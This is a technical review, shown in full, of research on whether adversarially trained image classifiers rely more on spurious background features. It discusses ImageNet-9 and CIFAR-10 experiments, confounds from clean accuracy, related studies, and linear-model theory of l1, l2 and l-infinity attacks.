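Matching the attack to the pretraining allows a fair comparison between the two copies of one backbone, but not between backbones, because the attacks on them differ greatly in strength. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, an l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows a change with an l2 size of up to 12.2, more than twice the largest l2 budget in the suite. At the low end, a budget of 0.5/255 is half a brightness level, a smaller change than an ordinary image file can store. The backbones attacked with the largest budgets also have the lowest clean accuracy. The ordinary ResNet50 has a clean ImageNet accuracy of 75.8%, compared with 74.1% for the one trained at an l2 budget of 0.25 and 56.1% for the one trained at 5. If the gap grows with the budget, the background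 may be helping more, or the same help may add more percentage points when accuracy is lower (the log-odds problem again).

The same problem affects the comparison between the clean gap and the gap under attack. Readers could check this from the accuracies themselves, but the plot shows only the differences between them.

### The missing crossed tests

Moayeri and colleagues did not report how each copy performs under attack on the other kind of picture. Xiao and colleagues ran all four combinations without an attack, on ResNet-50s trained from scratch:

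| Trained on | Tested on | Clean accuracy (Xiao and colleagues) | Accuracy under attack (Moayeri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Matching | 74.40% | Measured |
| Matching | Randomised | 51.36% | Missing |
| Randomised | Matching | 71.33% | Missing |
| Randomised | Randomised | 71.53% | Measured |

Adding and subtracting the third row's accuracy under attack splits the gap into two parts:

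$$\mathrm{TM}_\varepsilon = \underbrace{[A_\varepsilon(f_S, S) - A_\varepsilon(f_R, S)]}_{\text{different training, same test pictures}} + \underbrace{[A_\varepsilon(f_R, S) - A_\varepsilon(f_R, R)]}_{\text{same classifier, different test pictures}}$$

The first bracket is the effect of fine-tuning on matching backgrounds when the test pictures' backgrounds also match. The second is how much easier matching pictures are for a classifier that never learned to use their backgrounds. In Xiao and colleagues' clean results, the first is 3.07 points and the second is −0.20, so training accounts for the whole gap.

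Without an attack, f_R does equally well on matching and randomised pictures, but an attack could change that. A randomised background usually belongs to a wrong class, and an attacker may find it easier to push a picture towards the class its background already suggests. f_R would then do better on attacked matching pictures than on attacked randomised ones. Part of the gap under attack would therefore come from the test pictures, whatever the training backgrounds had been.

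The table's second row matters more for anyone who wants to use such a classifier. On clean pictures, training on matching backgrounds raised accuracy by 3.1 points on matching test backgrounds and lowered it by 20.2 points on random ones. If attacked pictures follow the same pattern, a classifier fine-tuned on matching backgrounds would be slightly more robust on matching backgrounds and far less robust on random ones. The loss may be smaller for a fine-tuned network than for one trained from scratch, since pretrained networks tend to have smaller background gaps. In their abstract, Moayeri and colleagues limit their claim to correlations that persist in the test data, so a large loss on randomised backgrounds would not contradict them.

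### Settings that the paper leaves out

The most important omission is whether they trained only a last layer on ImageNet-9, as they did on Waterbirds and RIVAL10.

If they trained only the last layer, both copies have identical features and differ only in how much weight they give to each, so the gap under attack would be fairly good evidence about the use of backgrounds. If they updated the whole network, the two copies may also have lost different amounts of the backbone's robustness. Classifying objects on random backgrounds is harder, so learning to do it might change the weights more and remove more of the robustness gained in adversarial pretraining. The copy fine-tuned on matching backgrounds would then be more accurate under attack partly because its backbone had changed less, even if it made little use of the background.

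The length of fine-tuning matters for the same reason. Li and colleagues' networks lost more than half their peak accuracy under attack as ordinary fine-tuning went on. Moayeri and colleagues give the learning rate and the number of passes for RIVAL10 and Waterbirds but not for ImageNet-9. They also don't state whether the fine-tuning included attacks, or how many steps the test attack took.

They also do not describe how they divided the pictures between fine-tuning and testing. They write that they tested each model on the same split that it was trained over. ImageNet-9 has separate training and test pictures, so "split" probably means the version of the dataset, and the test pictures were probably new. If some had been used in fine-tuning, the accuracies would partly reflect memorisation.

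Finally, there is no mention of repeated runs. With 4,050 test pictures and accuracies near 50%, sampling error alone gives the difference between two independent accuracies a 95% margin of about ±2.2 points. The margin here could be narrower because both copies are tested on largely the same objects, but the ±2.2 points don't include variation between fine-tuning runs. For a single backbone, a gap under attack that is one or two points larger than the clean gap would mean little. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance since it appears in so many backbones, although these are not independent tests because the backbones share pretraining data, fine-tuning pictures and test pictures.

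### The CIFAR-10 experiments

The CIFAR-10 experiments use no pretrained backbone, so uneven loss of robustness during fine-tuning cannot explain their results. They also vary the strength of the correlation, whereas the ImageNet-9 experiment compares only two conditions. However, the spurious feature is artificial, and Moayeri and colleagues themselves call the example contrived.

In the colour version, they add 0.25 to every pixel in one colour channel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and cap values at 1. Most pictures from the first five classes (such as aeroplanes and cats) become redder, and most from the other five (such as dogs and ships) become greener. The remaining pictures get the opposite tint. The ratio of the majority to the minority, ρ, sets the strength of the correlation. At 1:1 the tint carries no information about the class, and at 19:1 it matches the class group in 95% of pictures.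 In the lighting version, they multiply pixel values by 1.25 for one group and by 0.75 for the other.

For each value of ρ, they trained a ResNet18 from random weights for 20 passes, without adversarial training, and tested it on new pictures with the same ρ. Accuracy was higher when the correlation was stronger, both on clean pictures and under attack. In the colour version, the accuracy gap between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large under attack as on clean pictures. The gap was also larger under attack in the lighting version. As with ImageNet-9, the accuracies appear only in plots, and the text gives neither the norm nor the budget of the attack.

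The fourfold figure is a maximum. These networks were not trained adversarially, so with a large enough attack budget, their accuracy would all fall to almost zero and the difference between them would disappear.

Someone who saw only the tint at 19:1 could do no better than pick one of the five classes in the likelier group, and would be right 19% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Even such a crude clue helps a lot under attack, because it can rule out mistakes between the groups, and an attack produces many more of those. Suppose a network without the clue is right on 90% of clean pictures and 40% of attacked ones, and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. Five of those nine belong to the other group, so a perfectly reliable tint could correct at most 5.6 percentage points of error on clean pictures and 33.3 points on attacked ones.

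A fourfold increase is therefore possible even if the clue prevents the same share of errors in both conditions. It is harder to get from an equal shift in log-odds, because a small shift would require clean accuracy of at least about 93% and accuracy under attack near 50%. Anyone with the underlying numbers could check this.

The strength of the tint probably matters too. A shift of 0.25 is about 64 of the 256 brightness levels, while a common l-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 8 levels. To turn a red-tinted picture into a green-tinted one, an attacker would have to lower the red channel by 64 levels and raise the green channel by 64, so a budget of 8 levels allows only one eighth of the change. The attacker may still fool the network in other ways, but cannot swap one tint for the other. Moayeri and colleagues varied how often the tint agreed with the class but not its strength, so their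 result applies to a spurious feature that is large compared with most attack budgets. A faint tint might not help at all.

Average accuracy also hides errors caused by relying on the tint. At 19:1, only 5% of the test pictures have the unusual tint. If accuracy under attack on these pictures fell to zero, overall accuracy would drop by at most 5 points, and a modest gain on the other 95% could outweigh that. Accuracy for each combination of class and tint would show such a loss, as worst-group accuracy does on Waterbirds, but the text doesn't report it. As with ImageNet-9, there is no crossed test, such as attacking the 19:1 network on pictures with random tints.

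A tint also differs from a background in that it covers the whole picture, so the clue and the object share the same pixels. A background has its own pixels, so an attacker has to split the l2 budget between the background and the object. The CIFAR-10 results show that some spurious features can raise accuracy under attack when they remain predictive in the test, but they don't show whether backgrounds can.

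### Replications and related work

No one appears to have published a replication of either experiment, on the original backbones or on newer ones. Moayeri and colleagues write that they release all their code, but the paper does not link to it. The paper does link to the pretrained backbones, which are public, and ImageNet-9 is also public, so other researchers could repeat the experiment without doing their own adversarial pretraining.

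Wang and colleagues come closest to a follow-up, but they study the converse question. They train linear classifiers on attacked data and measure their accuracy on unaltered data in which the spurious feature is no longer informative. Their experiments use artificial data with two features. They leave real images for later work, partly because it is hard to measure how easily a classifier can separate the classes by each feature of a photograph.

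Newer backbones appear in work on ImageNet-9 without attacks. Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, fine-tuned six of them, including ConvNeXt, Swin and ViT, on four versions of the dataset, with two runs each. The four did not include MIXED-SAME, and the study measured how a network's score responds to a change of background, not accuracy under attack. The method shows a network two pictures of the same object on different backgrounds, reveals both gradually, and tracks the difference between the two scores. That difference may keep its final sign throughout, have the opposite sign for a while, or appear along the way and vanish by the end. Among cases with nearly equal total responses, the size of the response matched the network's independently measured behaviour 35.0% of the time, compared with 96.4% for the breakdown into these three kinds. Two classifiers with equal gaps in accuracy might likewise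 use the background in different ways.

*Top-GAP* (2024) presents a method that builds an assumption about object size into a network so that it uses the background less. On ImageNet, the method slightly increased robustness to attacks without changing clean accuracy. Attacks limited to the background also did less damage than they did to ordinary networks. These results make it risky to assume that a classifier which uses the background less will be easier to attack. They don't refute Moayeri and colleagues, though, because the method changes the network rather than the training backgrounds, and that change may affect robustness in ways unrelated to backgrounds.

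## Do adversarially trained backbones rely more on backgrounds?

In most tests, networks adversarially trained against l2 attacks lose more accuracy than ordinary networks when the background stops matching the object. Results for l-infinity training are mixed. Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate on ordinary photographs, and nobody has fully separated the two effects. All accuracies in this section are for unattacked pictures.

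### The twenty networks

Moayeri and colleagues compared networks that differ almost only in their adversarial training. They used the twenty adversarially trained ResNets from the ImageNet-9 fine-tuning experiment, ten for each norm, plus an ordinary network of each size. The adversarial training ran for 90 passes through ImageNet, with a three-step PGD attack on every batch. As a check, they tested ten Wide ResNet50s, which have more channels in each layer. The table gives clean ImageNet accuracy in per cent.

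| Training attack | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | Wide ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.79 | 75.80 | 76.97 |
| l2, 0.25 | 67.43 | 74.14 | 76.21 |
| l-infinity, 0.5/255 | 66.13 | 73.73 | 75.82 |
| l2, 0.5 | 65.49 | 73.16 | 75.11 |
| l-infinity, 1/255 | 63.46 | 72.05 | 74.65 |
| l2, 1 | 62.32 | 70.43 | 73.41 |
| l-infinity, 2/255 | 59.63 | 69.10 | 72.35 |
| l2, 3 | 53.12 | 62.83 | 66.90 |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 52.49 | 63.86 | 68.41 |
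| l2, 5 | 45.59 | 56.13 | 60.94 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 42.11 | 54.53 | 60.82 |

Accuracy falls as the budget grows. The five l-infinity budgets reduce accuracy by about as much as the five l2 budgets, which makes the norms easier to compare.

### Swapped backgrounds

Without fine-tuning, nine of the ten l2 networks had a larger background gap on ImageNet-9 than the ordinary network of the same size, but only five of the ten l-infinity networks did. The relative gaps mentioned earlier were 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet50 and 18.9% for the ResNet50 trained at an l2 budget of 5.

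On Waterbirds, with linear probes, all ten networks adversarially trained with l2 perturbations and six of the ten trained with l-infinity perturbations lost more accuracy than the normally trained baseline when the bird was on the wrong background. In both benchmarks, the gap grew almost steadily with the perturbation budget used in training.

We would expect five out of ten if l-infinity training made no difference. Nine and ten out of ten are much harder to attribute to chance, but the comparisons are not independent. Five l2 networks share each baseline, so an ordinary ResNet18 with an unusually small gap would bias all five comparisons in the same direction. The growth with the budget is better evidence in this respect because it does not depend on the baseline.

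The Waterbirds result is more relevant to fine-tuned classifiers, but it covers only linear probing. Full fine-tuning changes the backbone's features and might reduce or even remove the difference between the networks. Moayeri and colleagues did not test this on Waterbirds.

### Noise on the object and elsewhere

Two further tests, relative foreground sensitivity on RIVAL10 and relative core sensitivity on all of ImageNet, use noise instead of new backgrounds. For l2 networks, both measures fell as the training budget rose, so the object mattered less relative to its surroundings. For l-infinity networks, foreground sensitivity fell but core sensitivity did not.

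Moayeri and colleagues suspect that this exception arises because the spurious features have a smaller scale when there are 1,000 classes to separate instead of ten. However, only the RIVAL10 test uses a newly trained last layer, which could also cause some of the difference.

The core regions came from a ResNet50 adversarially trained with l2 perturbations. If this choice favoured any networks, it should have favoured other l2-trained ones. But their core sensitivity also fell, so the choice of regions is unlikely to explain the result.

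### Lower clean accuracy

A network that makes more mistakes of every kind could have a larger background gap for that reason alone. Moayeri and colleagues' relative gaps address the opposite bias, which is that a less accurate network can have a smaller gap because it has less accuracy to lose.

Xiao and colleagues found, however, that less accurate ordinary networks tend to have larger gaps. The table compares two of Moayeri and colleagues' networks with three that Xiao and colleagues tested. The relative gaps for the last three are calculated from their accuracies on matching and randomised backgrounds.

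| Network | Adversarial training | Clean ImageNet accuracy | Relative background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (Moayeri and colleagues) | None | 75.8% | 9.7% |
| ResNet50 (Moayeri and colleagues) | l2, budget 5 | 56.1% | 18.9% |
| ResNet-50 (Xiao and colleagues) | None | 77.6% | 7.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 (Xiao and colleagues) | None | 77.2% | 14.9% |
| MobileNetV3-small (Xiao and colleagues) | None | 67.9% | 19.5% |

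The MobileNet had no adversarial training, but its relative gap is slightly larger than that of the most strongly trained l2 ResNet-50, so a relative gap of 18.9% is within the range of ordinary networks. EfficientNet-B0 has twice the relative gap of the ResNet-50 in the row above it, at almost the same clean accuracy, so architecture also affects the gap. Dividing by accuracy on matching backgrounds doesn't show how much of the increase comes from adversarial training itself and how much from being a worse classifier.

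The l-infinity networks are a partial control because they are about as inaccurate as the l2 networks. If low accuracy were the whole cause, both groups should have larger gaps about equally often. On ImageNet-9, five of the ten l-infinity networks had larger gaps, compared with nine for l2. Low accuracy therefore probably doesn't fully explain the l2 result. But because gaps grow with the budget, the five l-infinity networks with larger gaps are probably the least accurate ones, and low accuracy could still explain their gaps.

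A better control would compare networks with similar clean accuracy, such as the ordinary ResNet18, which scores 69.8% on ImageNet, and the ResNet50 adversarially trained at an l2 budget of 1, which scores 70.4%. If the ResNet50 still had the larger gap, low accuracy could not be the reason, although the two networks also differ in size. Moayeri and colleagues do not discuss this pair.

Low accuracy may also be part of how adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds. If the training removes features that distinguish one bird from another but keeps those that distinguish a lake from a forest, a last layer trained on Waterbirds will give more weight to the scenery. Correcting for accuracy would then remove part of a real increase in reliance.

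### Household and corrupted photographs

Moayeri and colleagues also approach the accuracy problem by comparing two test sets. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects that paid workers took in their own homes, with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur or digital distortion, which damage the object and background equally but keep each object with its original background.

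For each network, they divided accuracy on each of these sets by accuracy on ImageNet. The ratio for ImageNet-C was about the same for all networks, but the ratio for ObjectNet was lower for the adversarially trained ones. They conclude that adversarial training makes networks less robust to natural shifts only when the shift breaks spurious correlations.

ObjectNet is an imperfect test of background reliance because it also varies rotation and viewpoint, which change how the object itself looks. A network that misclassified upside-down chairs would have a low ratio even if it ignored backgrounds completely.

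Like the relative gap, the ratio corrects for clean accuracy only if losses are proportional to it. If an ordinary ResNet50 scores 75.8% on ImageNet and 35% on ObjectNet, its ratio is 0.46. A network that scores 56.1% on ImageNet and loses the same amount in log-odds would score 18.0% on ObjectNet, a ratio of 0.32. The second ratio is almost a third lower, even though the new photographs reduce both networks' log-odds equally.

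The ImageNet-C result partly answers this objection, because the same arithmetic should also lower the ImageNet-C ratio, which stayed constant. But adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to pixel changes, which may help with noise and blur and so hide a fall in the ratio. The ObjectNet result is consistent with the other tests but does not show how much of the effect is due to low accuracy.

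### Wider networks and other architectures

The Wide ResNet50s mostly showed the same pattern. At an l2 budget of 5, the background gap was 50% larger than the ordinary Wide ResNet50's. As with the smaller networks, adversarial training reduced foreground sensitivity more consistently than core sensitivity.

In some cases, though, the absolute background gap was smaller for the adversarially trained network than for the ordinary one. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that lower clean accuracy may contribute to this. They also acknowledge that l-infinity training sometimes seems to reduce reliance on spurious features. At best, their theory allows an l-infinity network to ignore a spurious feature, but it does not explain why the network would use the feature less than an ordinary one does.

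They also tested MobileNetV2, DenseNet161, ResNeXt50, ShuffleNet and VGG16, each with and without l2 adversarial training at a budget of 3. The results supported all their earlier findings. But clean accuracy again differed widely between the standard and adversarially trained versions, falling from 64.3% to 43.3% for ShuffleNet and from 77.4% to 67.0% for DenseNet161. These five networks had no l-infinity versions, so the tests add no evidence about the l-infinity norm, where the evidence is least clear.

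### Evidence from other comparisons

Two years before Moayeri and colleagues' paper, Xiao and colleagues tried to reduce the background gap of a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, and it did not help. They report this result in a chart without stating the norm or budget. This is evidence against the idea that resistance to small pixel changes makes a network focus on the object, but it doesn't show that the gap grew.

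Adversarially trained networks were at a disadvantage in a test on unedited photographs. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) sorted the ImageNet photographs of each class by how strongly the class's spurious features appeared in them. For example, an otter in water ranks higher than an otter on land. For each of 89 networks, the study then compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation photographs in each of 357 classes.

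Every network did worse on the low-ranked photographs, by 10 to 30 points. Across the networks, accuracy on the two groups followed a roughly straight line, but adversarially trained networks fell below it. They were less accurate without the spurious features than other networks with the same accuracy when the features were present. CLIP, used without fine-tuning, lay above the line. (One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses the two, but the results section and the earlier work it cites support this order.)

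This controls for accuracy better than a relative gap does, because it compares adversarially trained networks with many others of similar accuracy. But it has its own bias, because the rankings come from the features of an l2-trained ResNet50. If other adversarially trained networks use similar features, the low-ranked photographs will lack the clues those networks depend on. The spurious features also include things that are not part of the background, such as human hands.

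*Concept Regions Matter* (2025), a study of 18 versions of CLIP, raises a more general objection to measuring background reliance by accuracy, because accuracy also falls when a network confuses similar classes. This is a particular problem for adversarially trained networks in tests with 1,000 classes. On ImageNet-9, however, confusing two breeds of dog does not lower accuracy.

The effect of adversarial training also seems small compared with the effect of the data. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues found that the gap between high-ranked and low-ranked photographs varied about three times as much between classes as between networks. Retraining the last layers of five networks, one of them adversarially trained, on the 100 lowest-ranked training photographs per class reduced the gap to below 5 points and lowered validation accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining the last layer can therefore remove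 much of the reliance on backgrounds without changing the backbone.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı et al., 2025), the largest recent comparison, found almost no difference. It collected 326 ImageNet networks and compared eleven adversarially trained ones with their ordinary counterparts. "Object focus", measured by the drop in accuracy when backgrounds come from other classes, averaged 0.93 for the adversarially trained networks and 0.94 for the ordinary ones, which was not a significant difference. Their clean accuracies were 74% and 82%, respectively.

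If object focus is the share of accuracy that survives the swap, these averages correspond to relative gaps of about 7% and 6%. This difference is far smaller than the one between 18.9% and 9.7%, but those two figures compare an ordinary network with one trained at the largest l2 budget. Hesse and colleagues do not separate the norms. If most of the eleven networks had l-infinity training, a common choice for large ImageNet networks, the result would agree with Moayeri and colleagues' mixed findings for that norm. The eleven networks are also much larger than a ResNet50, averaging 86 million weights.

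Across all 326 networks, more robust networks tended to have higher object focus. This does not contradict the l2 results, because better networks often score well on both robustness and object focus, however they were trained.

### Transformers and vision-language models

Hesse and colleagues include adversarially trained transformers in their collection but report only an average over the eleven pairs. No published study appears to compare a transformer's background gap with that of an adversarially trained version of the same network.

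Adversarially trained transformers need to be compared in matched pairs with standard ones, because the background gap varies even among transformers without adversarial training. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) found that DINOv2, a transformer pretrained on a large collection of unlabelled images, had a larger background gap than ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) found different background gaps in vision-language encoders that shared an architecture and a pretraining dataset. A difference between an adversarially trained transformer and a standard one could therefore easily come from the pretraining method.

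Object size also matters. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, tested a transformer pretrained with CLIP and fine-tuned on ImageNet. When the object filled a quarter of the picture, accuracy was 71.3% on its original background and 46.4% on a random one. When it filled a sixteenth, the corresponding accuracies were 44.8% and 7.2%. Adversarial training might widen the gap between backgrounds just by making small objects harder to recognise. Testing adversarially trained networks at several object sizes would show whether it does.

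The method of adversarial training may matter too. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a variant that also uses "inverse" attacks, which change the pixels to make the network more confident in the right answer. Networks trained this way attended more to the background than networks with standard adversarial training. When Luo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from ImageNet photographs, robust networks became less accurate on some classes and more accurate on others. They did not compare either effect with an ordinary network.

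Suitable vision-language models already exist. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes two methods, TeCoA and FARE, that fine-tune a pretrained CLIP image encoder against l-infinity attacks. TeCoA trains on ImageNet labels, while FARE uses no labels and keeps the features close to those of the original encoder. Comparing the background gap before and after fine-tuning would hold the architecture and original pretraining constant. No one appears to have published this comparison for either method. FARE would be especially useful for it if it also preserved most of the clean accuracy.

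## Why would a classifier under attack use the background?

If a classifier looks only at the object, an attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation there. If it also uses the background, an attacker limited by the l1 or l2 norm has to divide the perturbation between the two. A background that adds nothing on ordinary images can therefore become useful under attack. Moayeri and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect for linear models. The theorem fits the results of the previous section, where l2 training usually increased the background gap and l-infinity training had mixed effects.

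### The linear model

The model predicts a number instead of a class. Each input X is a list of features, some core and some spurious, which follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ. The number to predict is

$$Y = \langle X, \theta^* \rangle + W$$

where θ\* holds the true weights and W is Gaussian noise with variance σ_w². The true weight of every spurious feature is zero. A spurious feature may be correlated with the core features and so help to predict Y on its own, but it adds nothing once the core features are known. With unlimited data and no attack, the best weights are therefore θ\*, and the trained model ignores the spurious features completely.

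Now let an attacker add any change δ whose p-norm is at most ε. The loss under attack, L, is the average over all inputs of the largest squared error that such a change can cause. Having to find a maximum for every input makes this hard to work with, but a few steps remove the problem:

1. Write r = Y − ⟨X, θ⟩ for the error on one input without an attack. The attack changes the error to r − ⟨δ, θ⟩.
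2. By Hölder's inequality, the largest size of ⟨δ, θ⟩ within the budget is ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. The l2 norm is its own dual, and l1 and l-infinity are each other's. The attacker can choose the sign of δ to make the error larger, so the worst squared error is (|r| + ε‖θ‖_q)².
3. Expanding the square and averaging over inputs gives E[r²] + 2ε‖θ‖_q E|r| + ε²‖θ‖_q².
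4. The error r is a sum of Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian too. Its mean is zero and its variance is σ_θ² = (θ − θ\*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ\*) + σ_w². The average of |r| is then c₁σ_θ, with c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80.
5. Substituting these values and collecting terms gives

$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta) = c_2\, \sigma_\theta^2 + \left(c_1 \sigma_\theta + \epsilon \|\theta\|_q\right)^2, \qquad c_2 = 1 - c_1^2 \approx 0.36$$

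The loss now depends on the weights only through the ordinary error σ_θ and the dual norm ‖θ‖_q. Adversarial training trades some extra ordinary error for a smaller norm, but this does not always lead to spurious features. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) had already shown that, in the l2 case with uncorrelated features, the best weights are the true weights all reduced by the same factor, so a weight of zero stays at zero.

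### An example with two features

Suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The noise variance is 0.01. We compare the true weights, (1, 0), with (0.5, 0.5).

The true weights have σ_θ² = 0.01. The shared weights differ from them by −0.5 and 0.5, so

$$\sigma_\theta^2 = 0.25 + 0.25 - 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.06$$

Without an attack, sharing is six times worse. Against an l2 attack, however, the norm of the shared weights is only 0.707, compared with 1 for the true weights. At a budget of 0.5, the expanded formula from step 3 gives

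$$(1, 0): \quad 0.01 + 2(0.798)(0.5)(1)(0.1) + 0.25 = 0.340$$

$$(0.5, 0.5): \quad 0.06 + 2(0.798)(0.5)(0.707)(0.245) + 0.125 = 0.323$$

The table adds other attacks, along with the weights that actually minimise the loss.

| Attack | Loss of (1, 0) | Loss of (0.5, 0.5) | Best weights | Loss of best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2, budget 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.093 | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.035 |
| l2, budget 0.5 | 0.340 | 0.323 | (0.69, 0.25) | 0.264 |
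| l-infinity, budget 0.5 | 0.340 | 0.505 | (0.93, 0) | 0.322 |
| l1, budget 0.5 | 0.340 | 0.220 | (0.47, 0.47) | 0.213 |

The second and third columns compare two candidates, neither of them optimal. At an l2 budget of 0.1, the core feature alone beats equal sharing, but the best weights still include a little of the spurious feature. At 0.5, sharing only narrowly beats (1, 0), and a model with weights (0.93, 0) does slightly better than sharing, with a loss of 0.322. The optimum is stronger evidence for using the spurious feature, because its loss of 0.264 is lower than any model using only the core feature can reach. Without an attack, the spurious feature cannot lower the loss, so this is also a simple case of the "reverse effect".

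Setting the derivatives of the l2 loss to zero shows where the spurious weight comes from. The best weights have the form

$$\hat\theta = (\Sigma + \gamma I)^{-1} \Sigma\, \theta^*$$

where γ is zero without an attack and positive with one. The true weights (1, 0) are the sum of (0.5, 0.5), which responds to what the two features have in common, and (0.5, −0.5), which responds to the difference between them. The features nearly always agree, so their difference varies little, and the formula shrinks low-variance directions the most. At a budget of 0.5, γ is about 0.127. Training then keeps 94% of the common part and only 44% of the difference, which leaves (0.69, 0.25). To a model that must keep its weights small, telling two such similar features apart is a poor use of weight.

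### Norm and scale

Moayeri and colleagues explain the result as a game between the model and an attacker. If the model uses only core features, the attacker changes only those, which leaves the spurious features more reliable. When the attacker's budget is large enough, the model does better by using the spurious features too. If the model used only spurious features, the attacker would change those instead, and the core features would be more reliable. At equilibrium, the model therefore uses both.

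The argument fails for l-infinity attacks, where the attacker can change every feature by the full budget, so spreading the weight gives no protection. Changing the weights from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) halves their dual norm for an l1 attack and cuts it by 29% for l2, but leaves it at 1 for l-infinity.

The shared weights can regain their advantage if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If the feature is multiplied by 3, a weight of one sixth affects the prediction as much as 0.5 did before. The shared weights become (0.5, 0.167), and their dual norm under l-infinity falls to 0.67. Their loss at a budget of 0.5 falls from 0.505 to 0.301, below the 0.340 of the true weights. The attacker's budget is now small compared with the natural variation of the spurious feature.

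A larger scale is necessary but may not be enough. In the two-feature example, the best l-infinity weights include the spurious feature only if the product of its relative scale and its correlation with the core feature exceeds 1. Its scale must be more than 1.11 times that of the core feature at a correlation of 0.9, and more than twice at a correlation of 0.5.

Moayeri and colleagues also solved a version with two core and three spurious features. They measured reliance on the spurious features as their share of the squared weights. This share rose with the budget under l1 and l2. Under l-infinity, the model did not rely on the spurious features until the researchers scaled them up. In further l1 tests, the share levelled off at the proportion of features that were spurious, which would be 60% if six of ten features were spurious. An l1 attacker puts the whole budget on the largest weight,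 so raising a smaller weight does not let the attacker do more damage until it is equally large.

The share of squared weights is a relative measure, so it can rise while the model's response to the spurious feature falls. In the two-feature example under l2, the spurious weight rises to about 0.31 and then shrinks as larger budgets push all weights towards zero, but its share grows throughout.

Moayeri and colleagues trained one model on the core features and another on all five features, then randomly altered how the spurious features depended on the core ones. The model with all five features was always more vulnerable to this shift, even when it had the lower loss beforehand. For l-infinity, they multiplied the spurious features by 3. Each spurious feature had a correlation of only about 0.32 with each core feature. At that correlation, the same kind of calculation as above shows that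 the l-infinity model uses the spurious features only when their scale exceeds about 2.8, so it would have ignored them at a scale of 2.

### The same effect without an attacker

The formula for the best l2 weights also appears in ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the ordinary loss. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves that this penalty alone produces reliance on spurious features. The paper measures reliance by replacing an input's core features with unrelated ones and checking whether the prediction still follows the original label. When there are more examples than features, the average reliance is zero until the penalty is added, and the penalty has a stronger effect if the spurious features vary mainly along a few dominant directions. In CIFAR-10 pictures of boats and trucks, whitening the background to weaken those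 directions reduced the reliance.

They also show that, given enough data, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test error lies in a range where reliance on spurious features is positive and still growing. So some of this reliance is a by-product of good ordinary training, as long as the correlation holds in the test data.

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) compares adversarial training with penalties on large weights. Training against l2 attacks resembles ridge regression, and training against l-infinity attacks resembles the Lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. On records of 442 diabetes patients, l-infinity training and the Lasso produced almost indistinguishable weights as the attack budget or penalty varied. In linear models, the attack therefore acts much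 like a penalty on large weights, and the norm determines whether that penalty favours many small weights or a few large ones.

### How far the theorem reaches

Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their model separates core and spurious features completely. This simplification is reasonable for backgrounds but less so for a colour tint. Even with backgrounds, a network's internal features may mix core and spurious information.

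The theorem also assumes unlimited data. Ribeiro and colleagues derive the same dual-norm penalty for a finite training set, but when there are more features than examples, every budget below some threshold gives the same weights. These are the weights with the smallest dual norm that fit the training data exactly. Increasing the budget within that range therefore does not change the classifier's reliance on the background.

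A more serious problem is that in the theorem, a model trained without attacks never uses spurious features, whereas ordinary image classifiers clearly do. The theorem therefore cannot explain the cases where l-infinity training reduced the background gap, because its model has no reliance on spurious features to reduce. Bombari and Mondelli offer one reason why ordinary classifiers use these features. They study a random features model, a simple network in which only the last layer learns, and prove that with far more weights than examples it behaves like ridge regression even without an added penalty.

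Finally, the theorem concerns regression. Part of it carries over easily, because an attack on a linear classifier lowers the score of the correct label by ε‖θ‖_q, as Ribeiro and colleagues show. But the best weights can respond differently. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, study two classes whose features are Gaussian with means μ and −μ. If the features are independent within each class and have variance 1, and the classes are equally common, the accuracy under attack of a linear classifier with weights w is

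$$\Phi\left(\frac{\langle \mu, w \rangle - \epsilon \|w\|_q}{\|w\|_2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an l2 attack, q is 2 and the fraction becomes ⟨μ, w⟩/‖w‖₂ − ε. The attack subtracts the same amount whatever the weights, so the best ordinary classifier is also the most robust one, and l2 training has no reason to shift weight towards spurious features. The l2 result for regression therefore doesn't extend to every classifier.

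For l-infinity attacks, the best linear classifier reduces each feature's mean by ε and drops any feature whose mean is smaller than ε. If the core mean is 2 and the spurious mean is 1, setting ε to 0.5 lowers the ratio of spurious to core weight from 0.5 to 0.33. If the means are swapped, the ratio rises from 2 to 3. In this model, unlike in the regression theorem, l-infinity training can reduce reliance on the spurious feature below its level under ordinary training.

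### When l-infinity attacks reduce reliance

In January 2026, Wang and colleagues examined this possibility for spurious features that sometimes disagree with the label, as backgrounds do. They build on Wang and Wang (2024), in *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation*, who describe a dataset by two properties. The first is ζ, the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. The second is how separable each feature is:

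$$m = \mu^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \mu$$

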